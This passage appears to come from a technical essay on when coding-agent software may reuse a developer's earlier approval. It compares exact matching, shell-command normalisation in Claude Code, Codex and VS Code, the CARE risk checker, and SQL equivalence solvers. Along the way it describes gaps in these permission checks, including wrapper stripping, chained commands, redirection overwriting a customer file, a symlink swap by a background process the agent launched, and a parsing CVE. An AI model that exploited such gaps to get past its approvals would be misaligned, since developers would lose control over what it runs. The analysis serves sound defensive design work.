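Exact matching can also fail dangerously, by allowing a request whose consequence has changed since it was approved. The approved `DELETE` statement would remove 3,000 more orders after the colleague's import, and `npm test` runs whatever the settings file lists at the time. Names can also change meaning. In one of Thaler's examples, an employee called Bob leaves and the company later gives `bob@example.com` to a new Bob. An approval to send Bob the sales figures would then cover sending them to the new Bob.

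Defenders of exact matching can reply that the request was never only its text. The software can store an approval together with the circumstances that gave the text its meaning:

- the current folder and the account under which the agent acts
- digests, meaning fingerprints of the contents, of the files on which the action depends
- the version of the tool
- an expiry time and a maximum number of uses

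If any of these circumstances has changed, or the approval has expired or reached its limit, the software prompts the developer for approval again. If the record included everything in the state that affects the action, the new run would have the same consequence as the approved one, so the only remaining question would be how many runs the developer allowed.

It is hard to decide what the record should include. `npm test` depends on the settings file, the tests, the code under test and the installed packages. If the record includes all of these, every edit causes a prompt, but the developer wanted to reuse the approval because the agent edits the code between test runs. If the record includes only the settings file, the software will detect a new test script but not an edit by the agent that makes one of the tests delete the customer list.

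For the database, the software could store the IDs of the 40 orders the statement was going to delete. Once the first run has deleted them, any later run can only delete orders the developer has never seen, so the approval would cover only a retry after a failed attempt. That limit seems right for orders the shop can't recover, but it would be far too strict for the build folder, because the generated files are new each time and nobody cares about them.

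The version of a tool is easy to check when it runs on the developer's own computer, because a digest of its files will reveal an update, but a remote service is harder to check. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ETDI, in which the supplier signs a numbered definition of each tool. Software can then detect when the definition changes. However, the supplier can change the code on its server without changing the definition. To catch this, Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing code, developer specifications and observed network traffic across versions, which is a lot of work to support one remembered approval.

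An expiry time is easy to add. It limits how long the circumstances have to change, but it doesn't detect a change, and the colleague may import the old orders a minute after the approval. A shorter expiry also means more prompts. Yu and colleagues let the user choose between signing an approval for a single use and signing a standing one that allows unlimited uses until it expires. They suggest standing approvals for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. Such an approval fixes the operation but not its result, since the inbox will contain different messages each time.

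### Between the check and the run

The state can still change after the software has checked it, during what security engineers call the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. Suppose the developer has approved writing a sales summary to `report.csv`, and the software confirms that the file name matches. Before the tool writes anything, a background process that the agent launched earlier replaces `report.csv` with a link to `customers.csv`. The tool follows the link and overwrites the customer list.

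Zhou and Zhang's ZTAC system works out which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation. At run time, it checks that the operation reaches that same object.

The gap also affects a first approval, because a prompt may stay open for an hour while the developer is at lunch. If the colleague imports the old orders during that hour, the prompt still lists 40 drafts when the developer returns, but the statement they approve now deletes 3,040.

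The remedy is to check and act in one step. A database can delete the drafts inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The software compares the deleted order numbers with those in the prompt and cancels the transaction if they differ. Similarly, HTTP's `If-Match` header tells a server to change an item only if its version still matches the one the sender last saw. For files, the software can copy the project to a place where the agent can't write, check the digests there and run the tests on the copy.

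Copying a large project takes time and disk space, and a transaction can make customers wait while it locks the rows they need. Many services support neither transactions nor `If-Match`.

In the protocol of Yu and colleagues, the agent can't alter the call after the user has signed. This also applies to a long message if the signed description includes its hash. The protocol fixes the call that the custodian sends, but not the state of the service that receives it. If `send_invoice(order=1042)` takes the amount from the billing service's own records, and a colleague changes that amount after the user has signed, every check still succeeds and the customer gets an invoice for the new amount.

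## Second view: match commands after normalising their text

An exact-match rule requires new approval when the agent replaces the approved `npm test` with `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds, or with `npm test && git status`, which then lists the changed files. On the second view, the software should remove such differences before comparing the commands.

In the simplest version, a function N rewrites each command into a standard form, and the software reuses its approval of command *a* for command *b* when N(*a*) = N(*b*). Most products instead store a pattern, such as "`npm test`, followed by anything", and check whether N(*b*) matches it.

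Supporters of this view think that most of the variation in an agent's commands is superficial, and that the developer would give the same answer every time. For example, OpenAI (2026) changed its coding agent, Codex, to treat commands launched through `bash` and `/bin/bash` as the same for approvals. The two names usually start the same program, and treating them differently had caused repeated prompts.

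Text rules also take little compute and are easy to check. A developer can open the file of saved rules, see what the agent may do and delete a line. The same command under the same rules always gets the same answer. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex's command rules, describes how a developer can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests whenever it loads the rule. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own set-up, in which everyday harmless commands need no approval, while rules block particular dangerous commands or send them to a person.

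This view depends on reading the command correctly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software around a model, finds that permission problems are "less about rules than about reading".

### How a shell turns text into running programs

A *shell* is the program that reads a command line and starts other programs. Here is a line that searches the shop's order files for one customer:

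`cat orders/*.csv | grep "$CUSTOMER" > found.txt && echo "Done; no errors"`

Roughly, the shell does four things with it:

1. It divides the line into commands. The `|` (a *pipe*) feeds the output of `cat` into `grep`, and `&&` runs `echo` only if the search succeeds. A semicolon would normally separate two commands, but the one in "Done; no errors" is inside quotation marks, so it is ordinary text.
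2. It expands abbreviations. It replaces `$CUSTOMER` with the value of that variable and `orders/*.csv` with the names of all matching files. Other lines contain a *command substitution*, which runs a further command and inserts its output.
3. It sets up *redirection*. The `>` sends the results to `found.txt` and replaces whatever that file contained.
4. It finds the programs called `cat` and `grep` by looking through a list of folders, and starts each with its list of arguments.

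At each step, the text can be a poor guide to what the command does. A checker that splits the line at every semicolon will treat half of a message as a command. The text doesn't show which customer the agent is searching for or how many files it will read. `cat` and `grep` only read, but the redirection can destroy a file. Which programs those names run also depends on the list of folders the shell searches, so Claude Code asks before running a command that changes that list.

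### Claude Code takes the line apart

Anthropic documents how Claude Code decides whether a shell command may run without a prompt:

1. It splits the line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|` and a few similar operators, and at line breaks.
2. It strips *wrappers*, which are commands that run another command, from a fixed list that includes `timeout`, `time` and `nice`. It also strips settings for a few variables it treats as safe, so `NODE_ENV=test npm test` becomes `npm test`.
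3. It compares each part with the developer's rules. Every part has to match a rule that allows it or belong to a built-in set of read-only commands.
4. It checks any file that the line redirects to or from, as though the agent were opening that file directly.

Suppose the developer has chosen "don't ask again for: npm test *", and the agent proposes `timeout 30 npm test && git status`. Claude Code splits the line in two and strips `timeout 30` from the first part. The remaining `npm test` matches the saved rule because a final star after a space also matches the command with nothing following it. The second part, `git status`, is in the read-only set, so the whole line runs without a prompt.

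With `npm test > results.txt`, the saved rule still matches the command but doesn't cover the file. Claude Code checks `results.txt` against the rules for editing files, a list of protected paths and the folders the session may work in. If the developer has already allowed the agent to edit that file, the command runs. This works well for `results.txt`, but if the developer has allowed edits throughout the project, `npm test > customers.csv` also runs and replaces the customer list with test results. Both approvals were sensible, but the developer gave neither with that combination in mind.

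When the developer answers "don't ask again" to a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. For `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, and that rule applies whatever comes before `npm test`. This avoids many prompts, but if the developer approves a backup followed by a deletion this way, the agent can later run the deletion without the backup.

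Stripping a wrapper can also remove text that changes what a command does. If the tests add temporary orders to a database and remove them at the end, `timeout 30` may stop the run before the clean-up. A project can use `NODE_ENV` to choose which database the tests connect to. Stripping this text is therefore a decision about which effects matter, not only about how commands are written. Anthropic has in effect decided that these differences don't matter, which is usually what a developer wants.

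### Codex leaves complicated scripts whole

A Codex rule is a list of words, such as `["npm", "test"]`, which Codex compares with the beginning of a command's argument list. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, variable, wildcard, substitution, `if` or `for`, Codex treats the whole script as one long argument to `bash`.

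`timeout 30 npm test && git status` contains only plain words, so Codex turns it into two lists:

- `["timeout", "30", "npm", "test"]`
- `["git", "status"]`

A rule for `["npm", "test"]` matches neither, because the first list begins with `timeout` and OpenAI's rules don't strip that wrapper. The developer could add a rule for `["timeout", "30", "npm", "test"]`, but it wouldn't match if the agent chose 60 seconds. A rule for `["timeout"]` alone would be far too broad, since any program could follow `timeout`.

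The redirection in `npm test > results.txt` stops Codex from splitting the script at all. It compares the rules with this list instead:

`["bash", "-lc", "npm test > results.txt"]`

The first word is now `bash`, so the rule for `["npm", "test"]` doesn't apply, whether the output goes to a harmless new file or overwrites the customer list.

These mismatches don't always produce a prompt. Codex's rules apply to commands that would run outside its *sandbox*, which restricts the files and network connections a command can use. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that determines when Codex must ask the developer, for example before a command leaves the sandbox. Codex may therefore run both commands inside the sandbox without asking. The difference from Claude Code matters when the tests need something outside the sandbox, such as a database on another machine.

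Claude Code recognises more harmless variants of a command than Codex, which needs less knowledge of the shell. To do this, Claude Code needs a list of wrappers, a list of read-only commands and special treatment for redirections, and Anthropic has to get all of them right.

OpenAI has since widened its matching a little. The change that merged `bash` with `/bin/bash` also lets a rule for `["python3"]` match a command that passes a whole Python program to `python3` on the following lines. If the parsing is ambiguous, OpenAI keeps the earlier behaviour, including the prompts. But even a perfect parse of such a command identifies only the interpreter, and a prefix rule doesn't limit the program passed to it.

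GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft for Copilot's permission checks, handles redirection in a third way, by extracting only the name of each program. `npm test` and `npm test > results.txt` both yield `npm`, so the result doesn't show that the second command writes to a file. GitHub states that the result must not be treated as proof that a command is safe.

### How many words of the approval to keep

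How much a saved approval covers depends on where its prefix ends. If a user approves `git status`, saving only `git` would also approve commands that delete files or publish code. The second word determines what a git command does, while in `npm run build` it is the third. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. One of them, OpenCode, uses a table of about 130 entries to decide how many words of a command to keep, such as two for git and three for `npm run`.

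Visual Studio Code suggests prefixes and also accepts patterns that developers write themselves. One of its examples allows `git status` with nothing after it and `git show` with anything after it.

Small details of a pattern can change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `ls *` matches `ls -la`, but `ls*`, without the space, also matches `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. A star in the middle is riskier. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives the example `git * main`, which matches both `git merge main`, which combines two lines of work on the developer's computer, and `git push origin main`, which publishes to a server. Claude Code now warns at startup when a rule that allows commands has a star in that position.

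Prefixes also miss commands that do the same thing. A Codex rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, matches `gh pr view 7888 --repo openai/codex` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, where the agent has put the option earlier. A checker could move options into a standard order, but it would need a separate grammar for `gh` and for every other program.

For some programs, no short prefix is safe. `find` searches for files, but with `-delete` it removes what it finds. Claude Code therefore doesn't let a rule for `find *` approve a deletion. A developer who wants to stop the prompts for `find build -type f -delete` has to write a rule for that exact command. Similarly, `devbox run` runs whatever command follows it, so Anthropic advises including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`.

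Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow. This is a sensible precaution, but the developer sees `npm test *` and needs some knowledge of the testing tool to work out what the star might stand for.

### Why permission needs a stricter match than refusal

A command line can have several parts. In Claude Code, the saved rules approve the line only if *every* part either matches a rule that allows it or is read-only. A rule that forbids something applies if *any* part matches it. Visual Studio Code works the same way, and in Codex the strictest result for any part decides the outcome for the line.

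Since a false match is dangerous for a permission but not for a refusal, as Thaler explained, the software should read permissions narrowly and refusals widely, and Anthropic applies this to several steps of the procedure:

- Claude Code looks inside command substitutions and loops for anything forbidden.
- A forbidding rule for `rm` still matches if the agent sets a variable first. An allowing rule doesn't match past such a setting, unless the variable is one of the few that Claude Code treats as safe.
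- A *symbolic link* is a file name that leads to another file. If the agent reads through a link, an allowing rule must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a forbidding rule needs to match only one of them. A link inside the project therefore can't open up a private key stored elsewhere.

Claude Code orders its rules for the same reason. It checks forbidding rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allowing rules, and a more specific rule gets no priority. If the developer forbids every command beginning with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, an allowing rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect, even though that command only lists files. This is sometimes annoying, but it prevents an old approval from overriding a later ban. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists such overrides among the faults a permission system should exclude.

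If software allowed commands it couldn't read, the least comprehensible commands would be the easiest to run. Claude Code asks the user before running a command it can't read. It also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis stops there. GitHub refuses a command when its parser finds no command name, unless a rule matches the full text.

Normalisation can treat different names as the same command when they mean the same thing. In Microsoft's PowerShell, `gci`, `ls` and `dir` are all short names for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder's contents. Claude Code maps them to the full name before matching and ignores capitalisation, so one rule covers every spelling. The mapping depends on the shell, because in Bash `ls` is a separate program.

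Checking each part separately still misses what the parts do together. One approval may let the agent read the order files, and another may let it send figures to a statistics service. A pipe between the two commands could then send the orders to that service. Claude Code checks for a few such combinations. For example, it prompts for approval when a line changes to a different folder and then runs git, even if each part is read-only. But these checks only cover combinations that someone thought of in advance.

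Strict matching can also lead a user to abandon a careful set of rules. *Stop asking me* (2026), a practitioner's account of Claude Code, describes a week of work on more than 80 patterns. The prompts continued, largely because the agent kept chaining commands, for example to change folder, fetch new code and show the first five lines of its history. The practitioner eventually replaced the patterns with one broad allowance. This is a single case, and Claude Code's current documentation describes better handling of chains.

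### CARE: normalise first, then look for danger

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a checker works when it normalises commands without running them. CARE checks whether a command is dangerous, not whether an earlier approval applies to it. The answers can differ, because a developer may have approved a dangerous deletion or never approved a harmless command. However, CARE's first stage is the kind of normalisation that a matching rule needs.

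CARE's normalisation stage applies a fixed series of rewrites. It unwraps commands that one shell passes to another, standardises quotation marks and escaped characters, and decodes some encoded text. The rewriting is idempotent, so applying it a second time changes nothing (N(N(c)) = N(c)). CARE checks both the original command and the rewritten one. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery".

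The bound exists because a normaliser would generally have to run a command substitution to find out what it will insert, and running it could already do the damage. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a similar tool that rewrites the text with simple rules. One reason the paper gives for not building a full shell parser is that it would make it tempting to evaluate substitutions as well.

CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They reflect what kind of program it runs, which paths it reads or writes, whether it fits any of 139 known risky patterns, and how suspicious its structure is. The total is

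0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one of the signals is strong enough by itself, and otherwise asks a language model. In one example, an agent copies a build folder to another computer. The program scores 0.40, the pattern 0.75 and the rest 0, for a total of 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345. This is just below 0.35, so CARE asks the model, which allows the copy.

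Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and wrongly blocked 3 of the safe ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous, was 85.64%. The next-best checker scored 73.09%.

Without the language model, CARE caught the same dangerous commands with 6 false alarms instead of 3. It took 0.34 milliseconds per command, compared with 17 to 460 for the checkers built on language models. This supports the claim that text rules are fast, although few developers would notice even a half-second delay compared with the time a test run takes.

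Normalisation seems to help with disguised commands. In a test with 250 of them, CARE without the model caught 91.6%, while a short list of text patterns caught 39.2%. But CARE also flagged 13.2% of the safe commands in that test, compared with 0.4% for the patterns, so part of the gain comes from flagging more commands in general.

Liu and colleagues also tested CARE with parts removed. F1 fell by 1.79 percentage points without the layer that parses the command's structure, 16.95 points without path analysis, and 26.68 points without the knowledge of what different programs do. Normalising the text makes commands comparable, but most of CARE's success comes from information about effects that people had to add by hand.

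At realistic rates of dangerous commands, most of CARE's alarms would be false. If 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones in every 10,000, miss the other 24 and block about 90 safe ones. It also checks each command separately, so it can't detect a plan whose commands are dangerous only in combination. Liu and colleagues call the result partial risk reduction and recommend using a sandbox as well.

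### What the makers don't promise

Anthropic warns that patterns which try to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile". For example, a developer may want to let `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, contact only one site. But there are many ways to write the same request, and an address on one site can forward to another. Anthropic recommends restricting such programs and giving the agent a separate web tool whose rules check the site's name. Anthropic also says in its documentation that rules forbidding a program cover the form in which the agent usually writes the command and aren't a security boundary around the program.

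Visual Studio Code describes its automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Its parser may miss commands in a line, parses commands for two other shells with the Bash grammar, and detects only some of the ways a command can write to a file.

Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-66032, a publicly registered flaw in earlier versions of Claude Code. Claude Code's check for read-only commands could misread certain spellings, so a command that wasn't read-only could pass. The rule itself was reasonable, but the checker interpreted the command differently from the shell. To exploit this, an attacker would typically have needed to get untrusted text in front of the agent first.

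Better parsing can remove disagreements of that kind, but it can't recover information that was never in the text. Even a flawless parser would reduce `timeout 30 npm test` to `npm test`, whose effect still depends on the settings file. Rules about files also don't cover file access inside programs. For example, a rule that forbids reading the customer list stops Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Both Anthropic and Visual Studio Code's documentation recommend the sandbox for limits that have to hold whatever the command looks like.

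## Third view, for databases: prove that two SQL statements agree

SQL statements are easier to reason about than shell commands because SQL has a mathematical meaning. A *query*, which reads data, is a function from the contents of the tables to a result. One can sometimes prove that two queries return the same result for every possible database. On this view, the software reuses an approval when it has such a proof and prompts the developer otherwise.

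Rewriting a query often changes its result, which is one reason to want a proof. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study of more than 3,100 rewrites that language models proposed for production queries. About a third returned different results from the originals.

### Fingerprints that leave out the constants

Databases already group similar statements, for a different purpose. PostgreSQL's *pg_stat_statements* documents a module that records how often each kind of statement runs and how long it takes. The module replaces constants with placeholders such as `$1` and hashes the structure of the statement. In the documentation's sample output, 3,000 updates to the balances of bank branches share one entry:

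`UPDATE pgbench_branches SET bbalance = bbalance + $1 WHERE bid = $2`

This suits an administrator looking for slow statements, who doesn't care which branch each update changed. For approvals, it removes the most important information. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 1` and `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 2` have the same fingerprint, so an approval to delete order 1 would cover deleting any order. The module also ignores the length of a list of constants, so an approval to delete seven listed orders would cover deleting eight thousand.

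A matching rule that kept the constants in the fingerprint would still cause needless prompts, because PostgreSQL gives different fingerprints to statements that differ only in a table's alias (a temporary short name). To recognise statements with different structures as equivalent, the software has to analyse what they do.

### Conjunctive queries and the Chandra–Merlin theorem

A *conjunctive query* combines rows from one or more tables and keeps the combinations that meet a list of equalities joined by AND. Suppose the developer has approved this query, which lists every customer with a draft order:

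`SELECT DISTINCT a.customer FROM orders a WHERE a.status = 'draft'`

The agent now proposes a longer one, which joins the orders table to itself:

`SELECT DISTINCT a.customer FROM orders a, orders b WHERE a.customer = b.customer AND a.status = 'draft'`

DISTINCT removes repeated rows from the result. Assume that every order has a customer, and write each row of the table as orders(id, customer, status). The short query then looks for one pattern and the long query for two:

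- short: orders(i, c, draft)
- long: orders(i, c, draft) and orders(j, c, s)

Both queries return c. Replacing j with i and s with draft, while leaving i and c unchanged, turns both patterns of the long query into orders(i, c, draft), the short query's only pattern. So whenever the short query returns a customer, the long query returns the same customer by using the same order twice. In the other direction, the short query's pattern is the first pattern of the long one, with no letters changed, so the short query returns every customer the long one does. The two queries therefore return the same customers, and the self-join is redundant.

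One query is *contained* in another if its results are always among the other's. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that a conjunctive query Q is contained in a conjunctive query R exactly when the variables and constants of R can be mapped to those of Q so that every row R requires becomes a row Q requires. The mapping must preserve constants and the returned columns.

If there is no mapping, Q and R give different results on a tiny database made by replacing each letter in Q with a made-up value and storing one row per pattern. Q returns a result there that R does not, because any way for R to return it would be a mapping.

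*Quantum Computing for Query Containment of Conjunctive Queries* (2026) points out that a program can try every possible mapping. The problem is NP-complete, so a mapping is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Trying every mapping is still practical for short queries. With five patterns in each query, there are at most 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings to try.

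### Duplicates break the equivalence

Without DISTINCT, the two queries can return different results. Suppose Mia has one draft order and two paid ones. The short query returns her name once, but the long one returns it three times because it pairs the draft with each of her three orders. If the agent sends one reminder per row, Mia gets three emails instead of one.

Duplicates can also distort sums. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which Jane places one $1,000 order containing a laptop and a phone. A query that joins orders to their items and sums the order amounts counts the order twice, so it returns $2,000 as her total spending.

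Counting duplicates changes how hard the problems are, as a survey of known results by Badia, Noguera and colleagues (2026), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings*, shows:

| Queries | Containment | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, ignoring duplicates | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunctive, counting duplicates | open | as hard as graph isomorphism |
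| Unions of conjunctive queries, counting duplicates | undecidable | as hard as graph isomorphism |

*Graph isomorphism* is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. It appears here because two conjunctive queries that count duplicates are equivalent only if they are essentially the same query with renamed variables.

The open entry, containment with duplicates, matters for approvals to read data. If a new query is contained in the approved one, it returns no row that the approved one wouldn't, so the approval can cover it. Counts can also disclose information, since three copies of Mia's name reveal that she has three orders. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) reports that containment with duplicates has been open for more than thirty years, and Badia and colleagues still listed it as open in October 2026. Konstantinidis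 and colleagues prove the problem decidable when the contained query belongs to a new class, but their method can take doubly exponential time.

Suciu (2026) notes in a lecture that equivalence is decidable for conjunctive queries but not for SQL in general. Features such as NOT EXISTS make it undecidable because they let a query express any first-order logic statement about the database. To decide whether such a query always returns nothing, a program must decide whether some finite database makes the statement true, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can do this for every statement.

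### How solvers compare queries

Software for comparing queries either tries to prove that they agree on every database or searches for a *counterexample*, a database on which they differ.

Both kinds often use an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. In Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, each query becomes a function f(t) that gives the number of times the row t appears in the result. One of their examples lists hotels with fewer than four stars and then adds all hotels that cost less than 500, keeping duplicates. The other query lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. Write hotel(t) for the number of copies of t in the table, and let a condition in brackets equal 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise:

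f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]

f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4]

The SMT solver looks for a table and a row t for which f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t). Any table with a hotel that costs less than 500 will do.

Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026), in *SeQLean*, compare the methods of earlier systems and where each one stops:

- Cosette (2017) has a definition of SQL written in a proof assistant, but it compares queries with an SMT solver that considers only tables up to a fixed size.
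- UDP (2018) rewrites queries into an algebraic normal form. Its results depend on 39 laws that it assumes without proof.
- SPES, introduced in *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (2020), normalises both queries and proves equivalence with duplicates counted. Its users have to trust the rewriting rules.
- SQLSolver (2024) reduces the comparison to arithmetic on whole numbers. It replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, so it can't prove facts that depend on multiplication.
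- QED (2024) can prove equivalence for tables of any size, but it treats averages and sums as black boxes. It can't show that an average equals the sum divided by the count.
- VeriEQL (2024) supports more of SQL than the others, including missing values and many rules about the data, but its answer holds only up to a chosen table size.

A limit on table size can hide large differences between queries. Suppose one query lists customers with more than 150 orders and another lists those with more than 200. On every table with at most 150 rows, both return nothing. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* found that in one set of tests, a fifth of the pairs VeriEQL had reported as "checked" weren't equivalent, and two of them needed a counterexample with over a thousand rows.

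For conjunctive queries, the same paper proves a limit on the size of the databases such a search has to try. If two queries differ at all, they differ on a database with at most 2ʷ × n rows, where n is the number of table references in a query and w is the number of columns it reads whose values can add copies to the result. A search that finds no difference up to that limit therefore proves that the queries agree. One example compares a list of the distinct names of VIP customers with a list that repeats a name for each customer who has it. Here w and n are both 1, so the limit is two rows, and it takes two VIP customers with the same name to show the difference. The proof assumes that the stored tables contain no duplicate rows.

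### How many pairs the solvers settle

Results depend heavily on the test set. *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026) ran two solvers on 180 pairs of analytical queries and their reference rewrites. SQLSolver proved 14 pairs equivalent, gave no answer for 115 and ran out of time on 51. VeriEQL accepted 51 pairs, but it checked them only on tables with at most one row, which can't reveal most problems with duplicates. It returned an error on the other 129 because it couldn't read or support their SQL. A matching rule built on SQLSolver would have prompted for at least 166 of the 180 pairs.

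Tools have been much more successful at finding differences. Ding and colleagues tested SQLution on queries that a language model had written for Spider, a standard set of questions about databases. They paired each query with the reference answer, which gave 271 pairs that weren't equivalent. With up to four distinct rows allowed per table, SQLution found a counterexample for 269 of them. Two earlier systems, Polygon and VeriEQL, found 140 and 81, mostly because they support fewer SQL features. SQLution's median time was 8 milliseconds on the pairs that both it and Polygon could handle.

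These figures don't justify reusing an approval whenever a search finds no counterexample. That rule would have wrongly accepted two pairs in this test, whose differences appear only with a larger search limit. An attacker could also write a query that behaves differently only on large tables. A counterexample is more useful in a prompt, where it can show the developer a case in which the new query returns a different result.

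SeQLean uses Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. It can therefore use existing mathematics that the SMT-based systems can't express. For example, suppose a query keeps only groups where the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x. SeQLean proves that this condition never excludes a group, because variance is never negative. QED couldn't prove this, and VeriEQL confirmed it only for tables of up to three rows.

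If SeQLean's own search fails, a language model proposes a proof or a counterexample, which is accepted only if Lean can verify it. The system settled 112 of 397 pairs from the test suite of Calcite, a query optimiser, and 42 of 64 pairs from the research literature. The language model contributed three of the proofs and seven of the counterexamples. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) similarly pairs a language model, which proposes equivalent queries, with a prover, which discards any it can't verify. *SQLGovernor* (2025) instead has a language model describe each query in structured language and then compares the descriptions. This works for more kinds of query but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

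Even a checked proof applies only to a model of SQL. SeQLean treats every result as a set, so it would count the two queries about Mia as equivalent even without DISTINCT. Its search also returned 15 counterexamples on the Calcite pairs, all wrong because its model differed from real SQL. Provers can also have bugs. *Verifying SQL Queries using Theories of Tables and Relations* (2024) describes an error in SQLSolver that its developers later fixed.

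### Comparing two DELETE statements

The solvers above compare queries, but most of the approvals that matter are for statements that change data. Simple deletions are easier to compare. A DELETE statement removes exactly the rows for which its condition is true. If the condition mentions only columns of the row itself, the database evaluates it separately for each row, so a solver needs to consider only one row.

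The developer approved this statement:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft' AND created < '2026-01-01'`

The agent now proposes:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft' AND created <= '2025-12-31'`

Write p for the approved condition and q for the new one. The software gives the solver two tasks:

1. Find a row for which q is true and p is not. The new statement would remove this row and the approved one would keep it.
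2. Find a row for which p is true and q is not.

If `created` holds only a date, neither row exists and the statements are equivalent. If it also holds a time, the database treats '2025-12-31' as midnight at the start of that day. The first search still finds nothing, but the second finds a draft created at noon on 31 December, which only the approved statement removes. The statements therefore aren't equivalent, but the new one removes only rows that the approved one would also remove.

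The first search is enough if the approval covers deleting any row that meets the condition, but not if it covers only the 40 drafts that existed at the time.

For conditions built from comparisons and addition, a solver can always settle both searches, given enough time. Random testing is less reliable. Gadgil and colleagues point out that it can easily miss the difference between < and ≤, because the two differ only for a row exactly on the boundary. They also suggest comparing queries to detect *SQL injection*, in which an attacker adds something like `OR 1=1` to a condition to make it true for every row. The same comparison would catch this in a DELETE statement.

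Some statements are equivalent only because of rules about the data, such as which statuses an order can have. SeQLean lets the user state such rules and reports which ones a proof needs. The software could store the needed rules with the approval and prompt again if somebody changes one.

Conditions that refer to other tables are harder to compare. A statement that deletes the orders of every customer whose account is closed depends on the customers table, so comparing it with another statement involves the general problem of comparing queries.

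To compare two UPDATE statements, the solver looks for a starting row that they turn into different rows, where a row that a statement doesn't select stays as it was. It finds none if one statement doubles a price with `price * 2` and the other with `price + price`, as long as the result fits in the column.

### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value as NULL. Comparing NULL with anything, even another NULL, gives "unknown" instead of true or false, and Aref and colleagues explain that WHERE keeps a row only if its condition is true. These two statements are therefore different:

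- `DELETE FROM orders WHERE discount = discount`
- `DELETE FROM orders`

The first statement keeps every order without a recorded discount, and the second deletes the whole table. A checker using ordinary algebra would simplify `discount = discount` to "true" and wrongly reuse an approval of the first for the second. To avoid this, the solver needs to record whether each value is missing. It will then find the row with no discount as a counterexample. If the database forbids NULL in that column, the two statements are equivalent.

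NOT IN and NOT EXISTS differ in a similar way. Suppose the shop has a table called `keep` listing customers whose orders should stay, and one entry is NULL. The agent first proposes:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer NOT IN (SELECT customer FROM keep)`

This deletes nothing, because comparing any customer with the NULL entry gives "unknown". If the agent then switches to NOT EXISTS, the new statement deletes the orders of everyone who isn't on the list.

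Aref and colleagues report that ordinary two-valued logic gives the same results as SQL's three-valued logic on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks. A checker that ignores NULL could therefore do well in tests and still wrongly treat a statement that deletes a table's contents as equivalent to a harmless one.

### Triggers, cascades, defaults and concurrent changes

Even when two statements leave the same rows in a table, they can have different effects elsewhere. A *trigger* is code that the database runs automatically when certain data changes. Consider these two updates:

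- `UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid' WHERE status <> 'paid'`
- `UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid' WHERE status IS NOT NULL`

After either statement runs, every order that has a status is marked as paid. But the second statement also rewrites orders that were already paid. If a trigger queues an email receipt for each updated order, every customer who had already paid gets another email. A solver that compares only the final orders table would report that the statements are equivalent. To detect the difference, it would need to include the trigger's code in the comparison, and a trigger can run a general program.

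A simpler case is a *cascade*, where the shop's database may be set to delete a customer's orders whenever somebody deletes the customer. Two statements that delete the same customers from the same state then also delete the same orders, so a proof about the customers table also covers the orders if there are no triggers. But the developer may not have known about the cascade when approving the first statement, so the prompt should show the orders that will also be deleted. VeriEQL accepts the rule that every order must belong to an existing customer, but this only limits which databases it considers. To compare statements that affect different tables, a checker has to include the deletions that the cascade causes.

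*Defaults* fill in columns that an INSERT statement leaves out. If the default status is "draft", adding an order without a status is equivalent to adding one marked "draft". A checker can read a fixed default from the table's definition. If the default is the current time, the checker has to treat the time as another input and give both statements the same value.

A proof that covers every database state is useful when several people change the data. Suppose the developer approves lowering a product's stock by one, and the agent reads that there are 10 left and proposes to set the stock to 9. The two statements have the same effect if the stock is still 10, but if a colleague has since sold two, the agent's statement raises the stock from 8 to 9 instead of lowering it to 7. A solver would find this case immediately, because the approved statement subtracts one whatever the stock is.

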